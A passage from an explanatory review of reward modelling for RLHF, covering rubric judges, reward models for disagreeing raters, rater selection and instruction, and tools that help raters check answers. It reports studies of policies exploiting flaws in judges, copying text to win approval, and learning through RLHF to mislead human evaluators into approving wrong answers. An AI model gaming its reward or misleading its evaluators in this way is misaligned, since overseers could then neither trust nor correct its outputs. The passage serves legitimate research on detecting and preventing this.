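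The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. If the emergency referral shares a group with two other criteria, the example answer scores 0.4. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the policy scored 35.0 on the rubric and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. That recovers over a third of the loss, but the untrained policy still scored much higher on the physicians' criteria. A language model assigned both scores.

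Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge to tell exactly when a policy began to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. Policies exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, a medical test, ordinary rubric training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

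Changing the scoring criteria during training gives some protection against over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always counted towards the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and a stronger judge graded its answers to new questions. By the end of training, the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak when about half the criteria were removed at each step, compared with 21.5 points when none were.

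## Reward models that represent disagreement among raters

A judge with a checklist still gives each answer one score for everyone. If raters want different things, that score is misspecified even when all the raters label honestly and the reward model fits every label.

Suppose 60% of raters find answer A slightly better than answer B, by 1 point, and the other 40% find B much better, by 5 points. If all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct this, because raters would make the same choices if the minority preferred B by only 1 point, and then A would be better on average.

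Training then exaggerates the majority's view, as it does any error in the reward. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that initially gives both answers equally often gives A 98% of the time after training.

Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets in which several raters judged the same material. In HelpSteer2, where raters score helpfulness from 0 to 4, the scores for a single answer differed by at least 2 points in 43% of cases. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on overall quality in 46% of comparisons, but they agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%. Some of these disagreements probably reflect careless errors rather than differences in what people want.

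### How much choices reveal about strength of preference

Real raters are inconsistent, which helps a little. If each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, the stronger a rater's preference, the more consistently they pick their favourite. In the example, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would pick B 99% of the time. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, so the reward model would correctly favour B.

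Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this cannot solve the problem in general, because a preference that is already strong barely affects choices by getting stronger. They put each person's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number c for how consistently people choose. If each person makes one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the best possible average benefit exceeds the benefit achieved by a factor of at least

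(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

This holds for any number of people. The factor rises from 1.08 at c = 1 to about 2.5 at c = 5, so the worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent.

RLHF does not reach this bound. With a limit on KL divergence, its worst case can grow exponentially with c. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, and its worst case essentially matches the bound. These are worst-case results, and typical losses may be much smaller.

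### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, the instructions they followed and information only they could see. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

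They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often voters prefer them to the other candidates, on average. This is because minimizing the training loss makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual average win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by actual win rate.

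The Borda count can disagree with both the average benefit and the majority, as in this example from their proof:

| Answer | Benefit to raters | Average benefit | Average win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60 |
| Y | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25 |

X beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and has by far the highest average benefit. The reward model still scores Y highest, because Y beats Z 90% of the time. Without Z in the data, X would come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included. Raters who want X to win can also exploit the rule by pretending to prefer Z to Y.

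Ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. It can misrank answers when some divide raters more than others.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

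P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version outputs probabilities for ten fixed scores. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects limited data and should shrink as comparisons accumulate. The spread here reflects differences among raters or their instructions, and it should remain.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. At first, the reward models could use the prompt to predict which objective applied, because most harmful requests were in the harmlessness data. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot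 into giving harmful answers. For each jailbreak, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

To be cautious, a developer can rank answers by a low percentile of their reward distributions, such as the 1st percentile. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. If a harmful answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by 1st percentile (−0.20 versus −1.33).

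| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Ranking accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Ten fixed scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
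| Ten fixed scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The better version made roughly half as many errors as the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, but was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. The distributions alone did not help, since ranking by the mean produced more errors than the ordinary model did.

The method also detected that the data mixed two objectives. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the mean-and-variance model trained on helpfulness and 77% for the one trained on harmlessness, but only 53% for the one trained on both. However, this was an unusually clean test, with two known objectives and a language model supplying half the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not train a policy on the scores.

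Comparisons alone also don't fully determine the distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If an answer exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both probabilities.

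With 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for a plain mean-and-variance model, and between 78.4% and 82.1% for mean-and-variance models trained with the extra labels. During PPO, gold reward soon fell with the plain model but held up with the models trained on the extra labels. Those labels came from a stronger reward model or a language model, so some of the gain may come from what that model had already learned. The gold model also gave only a single score, which could not measure how well the policy served people who disagree.

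A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two opposed groups of raters. Wang, He and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a score step by step, and draw 32 scores per answer. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of answers that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of answers on which raters nearly agreed, so separate clusters are only a rough sign that raters disagree.

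### Separate scores for separate objectives

If developers know which objectives conflict, they can score each one separately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes multi-objective reward models that do this for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. One of them, ArmoRM, covers 19 attributes.

The developer still has to combine the scores before training a policy. Suppose a harmful answer gets 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while a refusal gets 2 and 9. With equal weights the refusal wins by 5.5 to 5, but with 70% of the weight on helpfulness the harmful answer wins by 6.2 to 4.1. Separate scores make the choice of weights visible and let the developer change it without collecting new labels.

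Separate scores also require data that records which objective each label refers to. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is often impossible, for example when raters read the same instructions differently. Separate scores also don't remove disagreement within an attribute, and the HelpSteer2 ratings show that such disagreement is common for helpfulness.

### Rewards for a person or a group

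A personalised reward model bases its scores on both the answer and the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes variational preference learning, in which one network summarises several of a user's past comparisons as a list of numbers. A second network uses this list to score new answers, so the same text can get different scores for a user who likes formal writing and one who likes casual writing. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common failure in which the second network learns to predict choices without using the list, so the scores are no longer personalised.

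Other designs learn a few shared reward functions and give each rater a set of weights for them, as in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). If one function rewards brevity and scores an answer 4, and another rewards detail and scores it 1, the answer's combined score is 3.4 for a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.6 for a rater with the opposite weights.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions to split in the same proportions as the raters, without any record of who made which comparison. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Each function is then used to train its own policy, and users can choose among the policies or see answers from several. This keeps the minority's view available, but its weight depends only on how many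 raters hold it, so the minority in the opening example would get 40% however strongly they felt.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user. It used 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with criteria based on what the user had said they needed. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal criteria the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

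| Model | Arts (%) | Lifestyle (%) | Society (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given the user's criteria | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, without the user's profile | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, 3B, without the user's profile | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| Variational preference learning, 8B, with the user's profile | 62.7 | 70.5 | 66.7 |

The models in the main test knew nothing about the user, so the best result without the criteria, 75.9%, mostly reflects how much personal needs overlap with general quality. The answers that avoided the criteria were also slightly less helpful overall, which may have made them easier to spot.

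Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Having another model first turn those questions into explicit criteria recovered the loss and often gave a small improvement. The personalised methods were at a disadvantage because most are designed for several comparisons per user, and the benchmark has one question for each.

Ma and colleagues also used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy with PPO. The results are weak evidence for their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a faithful predictor of performance in these uses. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations were higher than those for two rival benchmarks, but with only six models, a correlation must be nearly 0.9 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came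 second in both tests. PPO ran without a KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting policy, so these results may depend more on how easily a policy could exploit each reward model than on how well the reward model ranked the benchmark's answers.

### Common limits and the choice of a rule

Personal rewards could reinforce each user's biases. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences, and that such narrow data makes the reward easier to exploit. It suggests combining personal rewards with a safety model shared by all users. Halpern and colleagues propose keeping the set of reward functions small and removing those that disagree most with the population. They prove that this need not distort the overall proportions much.

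A shared limit on behaviour is easiest to learn when people agree on it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if all users prefer safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, a single reward learned from their pooled comparisons will also score safe behaviour higher. The near-unanimity about harmlessness in MultiPref suggests that such agreement is fairly common. But the pooled reward also reflects the majority's other preferences, which can pull the policy away from what a particular user wants. Where people disagree about the limit, pooling their comparisons imposes one group's answer on the rest.

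Even if a reward model predicted exactly how much each rater valued X, Y and Z in the earlier table, the developer would still have to choose a rule for weighing raters against each other. Maximising average benefit selects X, the Borda count selects Y, and protecting the worst-off rater selects Z. The cautious score that reduced jailbreaks would also select Z, although Z has the lowest average benefit and loses most of its comparisons.

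Developers can at least make this choice deliberately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, and on what, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair, then applying a voting rule as a separate step, so that developers can change the rule without retraining. The shares are enough to apply the Borda count and majority-based rules, but not to calculate average benefit. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

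## Selecting and instructing raters

Every rule for weighing raters against each other assumes that their labels record what they want. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI changed how it chose and instructed raters and what it asked them, after a policy trained in an early project gave answers that the raters liked more than the researchers did.

### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with up to 60,000 human labels for each task. Raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. Under their written instructions, which were a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one contained information not in the text.

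The policy learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the policy's summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with only 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. So the labels did reflect the accuracy the researchers wanted. But the researchers also suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, because this let them work quickly.

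The quality checks were poorly suited to catching such a shortcut. Scale AI tested its freelancers on questions where several of its trusted raters had agreed, so the tests would have missed any habit that the trusted raters shared. The project also needed labels quickly, because it retrained the reward model while the policy was learning. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the project might already have used some of that person's labels.

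In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to treat as the worst kind of answer. The raters had no way to raise an alarm, and the researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The researchers suggest giving every rater the power to stop a run.

### Closer contact with raters

For their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters. They then wrote the full instructions. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

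The researchers paid raters by the hour, not by the comparison, which removed one reason to take shortcuts. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading the post. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a common pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and to show raters where they differed from others. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

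Agreement rates from the two projects need adjusting before comparison, since random picks agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. A simple correction is

(agreement − chance) / (100% − chance)

The agreement score is 0% for random answers and 100% for perfect agreement. The table covers Reddit summaries written by models not yet trained on human feedback.

| Who is compared | 2019, agreement (%) | 2019, corrected (%) | 2020, agreement (%) | 2020, corrected (%) |
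| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two raters | 46 | 28 | 69 | 38 |
| A rater and a researcher | 38 | 17 | 77 | 54 |
| Two researchers | 61 | 48 | 73 | 46 |

In 2020, raters agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. In 2019, they agreed with each other more often, as one would expect if they shared a standard that the researchers did not. But the 2019 gap is weak evidence, because the 38% has a margin of error of 5 points and the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, which contradicts its appendix.

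Raters' preferences also changed between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 such extracts did poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, the 2020 raters still preferred the first three sentences. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was strong and mostly agreed with the raters, because 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information not in the article. Some of the apparent label errors in 2019 may therefore have been fair judgements of bad reference summaries.

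The new policy did not rely on copying. In summaries from the version with 6.7 billion parameters, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the Reddit post, slightly less than the 49% for a model of the same size trained only on human-written summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length. It is unclear how much of this came from the better protocol, because the 2020 project also used much larger models, collected labels in large batches and filtered the posts and reference summaries. The protocol also took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' time.

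A single rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77%. If raters' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, the majority would have matched their choice about 81% of the time (3 × 0.72² − 2 × 0.72³). The shortfall could come from errors that raters share or from inconsistency among the researchers.

Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. In the 2020 project, excluding the raters who agreed least with the others did not help, and low-confidence labels were less useful than the rest but still worth keeping. These raters had already passed the training stage, so filtering might help more with an unscreened crowd.

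### Screening for sensitive content

The next project covered almost any request a customer might make, including sensitive ones. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- flagging sensitive text, with a target of 75% agreement with the researchers
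- ranking answers by quality, also with a target of 75% agreement
- writing answers to sensitive prompts, with a target score of 6 out of 7
- naming the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive text

The last part was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the law did not allow. The targets were flexible, and the final choice was subjective.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the policy had learned only this team's tastes. They hired more raters from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Ranking accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data and 69.6%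 for the group left out, so the reward models had learned little that was specific to individual raters.

The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3%. Screening therefore did not increase agreement, although it may have selected raters who were better at recognising harmful text.

Adding raters from the same suppliers cannot reveal a fault in the instructions if the new raters follow the same instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and raters may have rewarded any answer that hedged. The instructions also changed between stages. During training, raters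 put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about these. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected different priorities from those used to evaluate the policy.

### The form of the question

Raters can score each answer, choose between answers or rank several at once. Ziegler and colleagues first tried scores from 1 to 10 but abandoned them because good raters often used the scale differently, their scores drifted as the policy changed, and a careless rater could escape detection by giving nearly everything a 7 or 8. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, and the reward model overfitted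 when the researchers shuffled all comparisons together. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once stopped the overfitting.

In a more recent protocol, raters record the strength of each preference. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in languages other than English. They could search the web but not use language models. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers on a six-option scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each wrote one or two sentences to justify their choice.

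This scale records how strongly raters prefer an answer, which ordinary comparisons do not. Suppose three raters find answer A slightly better (−1 each) and two find B much better (3 each). The average is 0.6 in favour of B. But NVIDIA keeps only the three labels closest to each other, here the three −1s, so the dataset records a slight preference for A. The filter removes careless outliers, but it also removes strong minority preferences that the scale can record.

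The filter also inflates the reported agreement. The dataset has a weighted kappa of 0.89 out of 1, a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to careful hiring and partly to the removal of outlying labels and of pairs on which even the three closest raters were far apart. The score describes the labels that remained, so it is a much weaker guide to how often raters agreed before filtering.

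The strength of raters' preferences also varied with the company managing them. Raters managed by Scale AI mostly chose −2 or 2, while the scores from those managed by Translated, who judged the prompts in other languages, clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. The code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones but still drew firm judgements, so the source alone is less likely to explain the difference.

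NVIDIA's six options don't include a tie, so a rater who sees no difference must still pick a side. In a Bradley–Terry model, a tie can count as half a win for each answer, which gives a loss of −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so a recorded tie pulls the two scores together. Forced choices have the same effect on average over many raters, but any single label pushes the scores apart. NVIDIA excludes from reward-model training any pair whose averaged preference rounds to zero, which loses the information that the two answers were about equally good.

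Asking raters to explain their judgments in writing makes it easier to notice when they and the researchers use different standards. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, recommends combining written explanations with clear guidelines to reduce bias. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

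### Experiments on training and wording

The OpenAI and NVIDIA projects all trained policies, but none compared two rater protocols with everything else held fixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison, using a simple driving game instead of a language model. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The researchers taught people this scoring, which was the true reward, and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

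People can make such comparisons in different ways. Suppose a car is 10 moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for −2 points. Path B goes three moves towards the goal, for −3 points. Someone who judges by partial return, the points earned along the path, prefers A. Someone who judges by regret, the points lost compared with the best possible driving, prefers B, because A leaves the car 13 moves from the goal and loses 5 points overall. An algorithm that assumes partial return will misinterpret the choices of people who judge by regret, even if they make no mistakes.

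The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to an intervention promoting one of these rules. To encourage a rule, they displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. They then learned a reward from each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal driving, defined as achieving at least 90% of the possible improvement over random moves.

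| Intervention | Rule encouraged | People (intervention, control) | Shift towards the rule | Driving under the learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39, 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
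| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | None | Better |
| New wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | Significant (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New wording | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significant | Better |

The new wording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or decision-making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect as relatively small. In a version of the game with random teleports, the new wording did not significantly shift people towards the intended rule, and one question significantly shifted them towards a different rule.

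Raters who followed the assumed rule more closely did not always produce a better reward. Training people to use partial return changed their choices as intended but led to worse driving, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of recovering the reward from that kind of comparison. The assessments of driving also rely on reading graphs, without significance tests, and most groups had only about ten people.

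The results may not carry over to chatbots. Most RLHF for language models compares single answers, and the difference between these rules largely disappears in that case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more for language models that carry out long tasks. In those tasks the true reward is unknown, so a developer could not easily tell whether a new question had helped raters express their preferences or had changed them.

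### Confident errors and rater agreement

Better instructions have to help raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another to mark ten types of error, such as refusals, false claims and repetition. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. False claims and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalize them only weakly.

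Asking raters about each type of error separately did not fully solve the problem. The researchers sometimes paired answers with the wrong prompt. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more false claims and contradictions, although neither depends on the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged individual errors.

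Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers generally missed false claims that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more false claims than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this alone does not show which influenced the other.

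Hosking and colleagues' project was the only one of the six that did not train a policy. They compared existing models and found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

A developer who judges rater training by how often raters agree may abandon training that works, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. Suppose one of two answers contains a confident false claim, and each rater independently has a 90% chance of missing it and choosing that answer. Two raters then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, although each is wrong 90% of the time. If training lets them catch the claim half the time, their accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but their agreement falls from 82% to 50%.

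Agreement with researchers is a better check, but only for errors the researchers can spot. A developer can also mix in answers with known errors and count how many of those errors the raters catch. When answers are too long or technical for raters to check unaided, better instructions are unlikely to be enough, and raters need help checking them.

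## Helping raters judge answers they cannot easily check

Raters with clear instructions and good intentions will still approve some wrong answers if they don't have time to check them. RLHF can make this worse, because it rewards answers that look right to a hurried reader. Developers can address this by giving raters an assistant that helps them check answers, or by asking for judgements later, once the answers' consequences are visible.

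### Error rates before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on two tasks with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies and had people judge each policy's answers from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which version of the policy had produced an answer.

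The rewards imitated human judgement. One training run on the reading task used a reward model trained on people's verdicts in a similar task, and another used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

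| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF (%) | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators tried as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

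In one reading run, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss, and adding raters doesn't help at that point. If each rater is independently wrong 58.5% of the time on every question, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 63% of the time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how far these numbers apply to ordinary RLHF. They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the reading passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, this removed the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

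They then repeated the run with the general reward model, this time using a newer policy model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

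Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either. This is true of some labelling work, but the paper did not mention it. The human error rates still validly measure how those particular policies affected evaluators. They show what can happen when neither the policy nor its judge can check the answer, but they are a poor estimate of how often normal training leads to that result. Policies that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that better labels would help, if raters could produce them.

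### A critic trained on planted bugs

OpenAI tried to produce such labels with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to pick bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
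2. The same contractors compared several model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug, and rated them for accuracy, completeness and overall helpfulness.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic against it.
4. At the time of use, a search over 28 candidate critiques picked the one with the highest reward plus a bonus for each passage of code it commented on.

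Planting the bugs made it easier for contractors to label the critiques used to train the critic. It is hard to judge a critique without knowing what is wrong with the program, but a contractor who has just inserted a bug knows at least one thing a good critique must mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know whether a critique came from the model or a person preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time.

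To test whether CriticGPT could help reviewers, McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors editable reviews prefilled with its comments. These contractors often deleted some of the comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were substantially more complete than those by unassisted contractors, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own.

CriticGPT also reported many bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints. Contractors working alone did this least, and CriticGPT did it much more. Contractors assisted by CriticGPT were in between, because they filtered out only some of its false claims. Raising the bonus in the search produced longer critiques, which listed more real bugs and more false ones.

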